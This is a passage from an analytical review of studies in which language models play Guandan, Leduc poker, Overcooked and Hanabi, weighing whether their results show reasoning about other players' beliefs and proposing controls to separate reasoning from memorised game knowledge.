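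The contribution of pre-training had little to do with the meaning of words. In one test, the researchers replaced every word with a random one, so that an instruction about a fork and a table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". With all 20,000 demonstrations, the agent trained on this nonsense succeeded on 58.8% of new combinations, as often as the one trained on English. Li and colleagues conclude that pre-training gave GPT-2 weights suited to processing sequences in general. The agent also worked alone, so it had no partner whose beliefs could matter. Evidence that a language model knows something useful about other people has to come from later models, which read the rules of a game and play it directly.

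### Guandan, with a shortlist from a trained agent

Guandan is a Chinese card game for two teams of two. The players split two full decks, 27 cards each, and race to get rid of them. Partners can't see each other's hands, so a player has to infer from the cards already played what a partner needs and what the opponents can beat.

*DanZero+* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained specifically for this game. It learned by self-play, in which copies of the same network play each other. The network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the eventual score from playing the cards *a* in situation *s*. Once the actual score *r* is known, training adjusts the network to reduce the average of [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *r*]². This took 30 days on one server with four processors and one graphics card. A second network then learned in less than a day to choose between the two moves the first network rated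 highest, and the resulting agent beat the first-stage agent in 55% of games.

The first-stage agent won at least 82% of its games against each of eight rule-based programs, the top entries in a Guandan competition. It also won 71 of 100 games against ten graduate students who knew the game but were not professionals. Zhao and colleagues helped the agent by listing in its input the cards the other players had played and the cards still to come, so it didn't have to remember them, and by using hand-written rules to handle an exchange of cards between rounds.

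Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in GuanDan*, had general-purpose models play the card game GuanDan with three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt asks the model to predict what will follow from each move and pick the best. The first-order prompt also asks it to infer from past plays what cards the others may hold and how they tend to play. The second-order prompt adds a step in which the model considers what the opponents believe about its intentions. Suppose an opponent passes when the model plays a pair of nines. First-order reasoning suggests that the opponent has no higher pair. Second-order reasoning allows that the opponent may have one but is saving it because they expect the model to play a stronger pair later.

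A team earns 4 points when its two players finish first and second, and the losing team loses 4. These are average scores over 40 games against DanZero+:

| Model | Plain prompt | First-order prompt | Second-order prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −3.40 | −3.27 | −3.00 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | −4.00 | −3.62 | −2.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.97 | −3.14 | −0.88 |

(Yim and colleagues describe only the first stage of their opponent's training, so it may have been the slightly weaker version.)

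GPT-4 Turbo with the second-order prompt still lost on average, but by much less than the others. It had important help from a tool that scores every legal move and shows the model only the best five. The researchers added this tool because a player can have more than 80 legal moves, and the models almost always picked one of the first few on the list. They built it from DanZero, the earlier version of the agent the models were playing against.

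Without the tool, GPT-3.5 scored −4.00 against DanZero+, the worst possible result, with each of the three prompts. It also lost to a rule-based program that it beat comfortably when it had the shortlist. The paper gives no score for GPT-4 Turbo without the tool, so the −0.88 is the score of a language model and a trained agent working together.

The shortlist alone can't explain GPT-4 Turbo's results, because the model evidently chose from it better than chance. When Zhao and colleagues had a program choose at random between their network's two best moves, it won fewer than 10% of its games against one of the weaker rule-based opponents. But if the tool lists its five moves from best to worst, a model that favours the top of a list would play much like the trained agent without reasoning about the other players. Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with a control player that always takes the first suggestion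 would show whether this explains its results.

GPT-4 Turbo's gain of more than 2 points from the second-order prompt is probably too large to be luck. It is less certain that the gain came from reasoning about beliefs, because the first-order prompt slightly lowered the same model's score. The experiment also had no equally long prompt about something else, like the one Wilf and colleagues used for their story questions.

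### Leduc Hold'em, with the opponent's cards revealed

The Guandan prompts follow a design from *Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) for Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game. Each player holds one hidden card, and a shared card is turned up between two rounds of betting. GPT-4 reads the rules and the record of earlier games, describes the opponent's habits, estimates which card the opponent holds, and compares several plans. In the second-order version, it also describes its own habits as the opponent would see them, which helps it decide when a bluff might work.

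It played 100 games against each of four programs. Three of them (NFSP, DQN and DMC) had learned from play. The fourth, CFR+, calculates a strategy close to the Nash equilibrium.

| Opponent | GPT-4's chips after 100 games | CFR+'s chips against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | +142 | +21 |
| DQN | +45 | +8 |
| DMC | +24 | +15 |
| CFR+ | −22 | |

Between 1 and 14 chips change hands in each game. If the typical amount is 4, luck alone would shift a 100-game total by about 40 chips in either direction, so only the win over NFSP is clearly more than luck. In another set of games, the researchers reduced the effect of the deal by replaying the same cards with the seats swapped. GPT-4 won 47 chips from DMC and lost 15 to CFR+ over 100 games each, which is consistent with the earlier results.

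GPT-4 won far more from the three learning programs than CFR+ did. This would be expected if GPT-4 was adapting to them, because an equilibrium strategy like CFR+'s doesn't try to exploit weak players. NFSP, for example, always called and never folded, which an attentive opponent can exploit. Adapting in this way counts as functional theory of mind only in the broad sense.

The belief prompts seem to have helped GPT-4 against DMC. It lost 72 chips with the plain prompt, lost 26 with the first-order prompt, and won 24 with the second-order prompt, mostly because it raised more often and made its opponent fold. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 games. GPT-3.5 lost chips on average with the same design, so the prompts' success depended on a capable model.

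After every game, GPT-4 saw the opponent's hidden card in the game record. Poker players don't usually get this advantage, because a player who folds keeps their card secret. Guo and colleagues also ran 50 games without this information. GPT-4 still beat DMC, but its winnings fell from 36 chips to 18, and its losses to CFR+ grew from 16 chips to 45.

### Overcooked and Hanabi with a familiar partner

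In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) used games in which all players share one score, unlike poker, which rewards a player for exploiting an opponent. They found that the gap between general-purpose models and agents trained for the task depended heavily on whether players could see the full state of the game.

In Overcooked, two cooks earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver, and both can see the whole kitchen. Pairs of GPT-4 Turbo agents beat pairs of trained agents in three of five kitchens. In one of these, where neither cook can make soup alone, they scored 180 and the better of the trained pairs scored 169.5. Trained pairs won in the other two kitchens, by 216.9 to 173.3 and by 190.8 to 140, so Agashe and colleagues are too generous when they write that the language model matched or outperformed the trained agents across all the kitchens. GPT-4 Turbo also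 had help from a program that converted instructions such as picking up an onion into individual movements and removed impossible actions.

The results were very different in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, so a perfect score is 25. On their turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of the team's eight hint tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Discarding a card restores a token. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a wrong card.

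The hints convey more than their literal content. Suppose Bob has one red card, and Alice uses a token to tell him so. She could have told him many other things, so he may conclude that she wants him to play it. Before giving the hint, Alice has to predict that he will read it this way, so she needs to know what he has already been told about his hand.

| Two-player team | Average Hanabi score |
|---|---|
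| Three kinds of trained agent | 23.9 to 24.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with two extra reasoning steps | 13.3 |
| The same, without interpreting the partner's moves | 10.3 |
| The same, also without checking its own move | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o with both steps | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with both steps | 1.3 |

In the first extra step, the model interprets its partner's last move before choosing its own. In the second, it checks that the chosen move is not a fatal mistake. Checking accounted for 6 points and interpreting for 3, so GPT-4 Turbo lost more through fatal mistakes than through failing to interpret its partner's moves. Agashe and colleagues also attribute the low score to the game's small margin for error. A low Hanabi score therefore only partly reflects theory of mind.

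### Play with a stranger

Two copies of a trained agent can develop private conventions, such as using a hint about red as a signal to discard the oldest card. These conventions work between the copies but fail with any other partner.

Agashe and colleagues tested this by pairing the Simplified Action Decoder, one of the three trained Hanabi agents, with two new partners. Both partners were trained by off-belief learning, which discourages arbitrary codes and keeps hints close to their plain meaning.

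| Player | With a copy of itself | With stranger 1 | With stranger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.7 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

The agent trained for the task lost more than half its score when paired with unfamiliar partners, while GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same with every partner. Because GPT-4 Turbo had learned from text written by many people, it did not rely on conventions shared only with its own copies. Each average covers only three games, and with the first unfamiliar partner, the two players' margins of error overlap. The scores also depend on how well the unfamiliar partner plays. Agents trained by off-belief learning score about 24 with their own copies, so they may have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by playing better than its copy did.

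In Overcooked, the unfamiliar partners were programs trained to imitate human players. GPT-4 Turbo's average score over the five kitchens fell from 183 points with a copy of itself to 144 with the imitators. Some of this drop may be due to the imitators' weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo was compared with an agent that had trained with a model of human play, once for each starting position in each kitchen, and did better in nine of the ten comparisons. But another agent, trained to work with partners whose preferences it doesn't know, matched or beat GPT-4 Turbo in five of the six comparisons available. GPT-4 Turbo had only one run from each position.

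Some specialist agents play poorly with unfamiliar partners because of how they were trained, and designers can reduce this weakness. The word-embedding programs in Decrypto had the same weakness.

### Hanabi in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have closed part of the gap. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. They used three conditions named after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

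- In Watson, the prompt describes the current state of the game, including what each teammate has been told about their own cards.
- In Sherlock, the game program also lists what every card could still be, and the prompt adds advice on strategy and asks the model to work out probabilities.
- In Mycroft, the model gets neither its teammates' knowledge nor the list of possibilities. It has to work these out and write them in notes for its next turn.

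Reasoning models generally scored above 13 points in Watson and the others below 10. With the extra help in Sherlock, the best averaged 15 to 18, compared with these results for other players:

| Player | Typical score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Agents that search through possible moves, playing with copies | Above 23 |
| R3D2, an agent trained on Hanabi, teams of two to four | 20 or more |
| R3D2, teams of five | About 18 |
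| Experienced people | About 18 to 23 |

Even the simplest prompt, Watson, included what each teammate knew. Ramesh and colleagues added this information because, without it, models kept giving redundant hints. Mycroft removes this support. OpenAI's o3 scored only 1.2 points lower with Mycroft than with Sherlock, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. The best models could therefore keep track of what their teammates knew, though with errors, while the weaker ones relied on the program to do this.

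The Sherlock prompt gave more help, but it lowered the scores of all but one of the non-reasoning models, including a 4.1-point drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models could apparently make little use of a long list of possibilities.

The language models kept more of their score as teams grew than some agents trained for the task did. Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier results in which trained agents' scores with unfamiliar partners fell from over 20 points in pairs to about 15 in teams of five. They also added one Grok-3-mini agent to teams of o4-mini agents. These mixed teams scored between the all-o4-mini average of 11.3 and the all-Grok average of 14.9. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and both had the same prompt.

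The same model's Hanabi scores vary a lot between studies. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, tested 14 models in teams of five and reported scores out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 30, which equals 7.5 on the usual 25-point scale. Ramesh and colleagues found that it scored above 13. They measured 14.2 in two-player games, while a third benchmark they cite gave it 6. Because one model's scores can differ this much, comparing a generalist in one study with a specialist in another is weak evidence of which plays better.

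Liang and colleagues also asked the hinter to explain its reason for each hint and predict how the teammate would interpret it, and asked the teammate what it took the hint to mean. Another language model then gave a first-order score for how well the hinter's reason matched the teammate's interpretation, and a second-order score for how well the hinter's prediction matched that interpretation.

Game scores had a correlation of 0.76 with first-order scores and 0.58 with second-order scores. Liang and colleagues conclude that reading a partner's intention correctly matters more than predicting how the partner will read one's own. With 14 models, however, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance, and a generally stronger model would do better on all the measures anyway. Individual models also break the pattern. Llama-3.3-70B had a good first-order score of 81.7 and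 a slightly higher second-order score than DeepSeek-R1 (69.8 against 68.3), yet it earned only 7.2 points in the game, compared with 30 for DeepSeek-R1. Llama's ability to explain hints well while playing badly is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

### What a model keeps from training on Hanabi

If a model learns to reason about partners by playing one game, it should also do better on other tasks with partners. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights.

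Training the model to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its Hanabi score by about 21%. The trained model gave early hints about 1s and then played those cards, which it had rarely done before. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning worked much better. The model saw about 6,000 situations from o3's games and earned more reward for choosing moves that a language-model judge had rated highly. Its score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 in the Sherlock condition and from about 1.7 to 8.3 in Mycroft. That put it within roughly 3 points of o4-mini, a much larger reasoning model, and ahead of every non-reasoning model in the study.

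The small model's training was short compared with DanZero's month of self-play, but it started from a pre-trained model and used judgements from larger models. Its skill at Hanabi therefore comes partly from general knowledge that those models had already learned.

The researchers then gave the model trained by reinforcement learning four tests unrelated to Hanabi:

| Test | Before training | After training |
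|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first set of 200 games | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second set of 200 games | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Questions about events in very long texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following instructions, average | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Competition mathematics, average | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In the guessing game, ten agents each name a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They don't see one another's numbers or know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. The improvement appeared in both sets of games and is too large to be due to chance.

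Ramesh and colleagues describe the result in this game as better cooperation outside Hanabi. It is weak evidence of better theory of mind, because an agent in the game has no individual partners to observe. A group can succeed if its members make small, steady corrections, and a model might learn to do that from many kinds of training. The gain on long texts also suggests that the model got better at keeping track of events, which would help in Hanabi whether or not the model understands beliefs.

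The experiment would be more informative if it added a test that depends on false beliefs, such as SimpleToM or Ackerman's game, and a second copy of the model with the same amount of training on a game where nothing is hidden. If only the copy trained on Hanabi improved on the belief test, the training would have taught it something about beliefs that it could use elsewhere. This may not happen, since training on good moves can improve only a model's play, as it did for the small model that Xie and colleagues trained on hide-and-seek.

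### General knowledge or practice?

Well-known games raise the same doubt as well-known story tests. People have written about poker and Hanabi for years, so a model may have read advice, such as hinting at 1s early in Hanabi, that it could not work out from the rules.

Training text about Guandan may have had a large effect on GPT-3.5's scores in the Guandan experiments. With the plain prompt, the model averaged +2.40 against the rule-based program in Chinese and −3.00 in English. Yim and colleagues think this is because most writing about Guandan is in Chinese. Some of the game's terms are also hard to translate, so the English prompt may have been less clear. Under either explanation, the score depends on more than the ability to reason from rules.

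Later training makes the problem worse. Ramesh and colleagues published records of 1,520 Hanabi games, and another 560 with every move rated, so that others could train models on them. Guo and colleagues released their poker games partly for the same purpose. A company can train a new model on these games without saying so.

Prompts are a third source of skill. Lupu and colleagues propose a strict rule for Decrypto, under which a generalist's prompt is part of the game and nobody may tune it for a particular player. A specialist's prompt is part of the agent. Suspicion-Agent and the Guandan players are specialists by this rule, even though their language models had no extra training. The models in the Sherlock condition are also specialists, while Watson comes closest to a test of generalists.

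Researchers can use several controls to separate these influences:

- **Training the same network without text.** Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2's architecture, and it gives the most direct measure of what pre-training adds. It works only when the agent goes on to train on the task, because a network with random weights can't read the rules of a game.
- **Changing the words.** Li and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary, and Riemer and colleagues replaced the usual names of actions with letters or nonsense. A score that survives this doesn't depend on associations with the names, though a model may still recognise a famous game from its rules.
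- **Changing the rules.** In a version of Hanabi in which the stacks run from 5 down to 1, a player that repeats standard advice would hint at 1s too early, while one that reasons from the rules would start with 5s.
- **Using new content.** Decrypto's 680 keywords allow more than 8.8 billion different sets of four, so a model can't succeed by remembering old games.
- **Giving both sides the same partners.** If a generalist and a specialist each play with the same set of strangers, neither gains from sharing habits with a copy of itself or from having a stronger teammate.

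Agashe and colleagues paired GPT-4 Turbo with unfamiliar partners but kept Hanabi's standard rules. Its steady scores could therefore come from working out what a partner means or from familiarity with how people usually play the game. Changing the rules and the partner together would help to distinguish these explanations.
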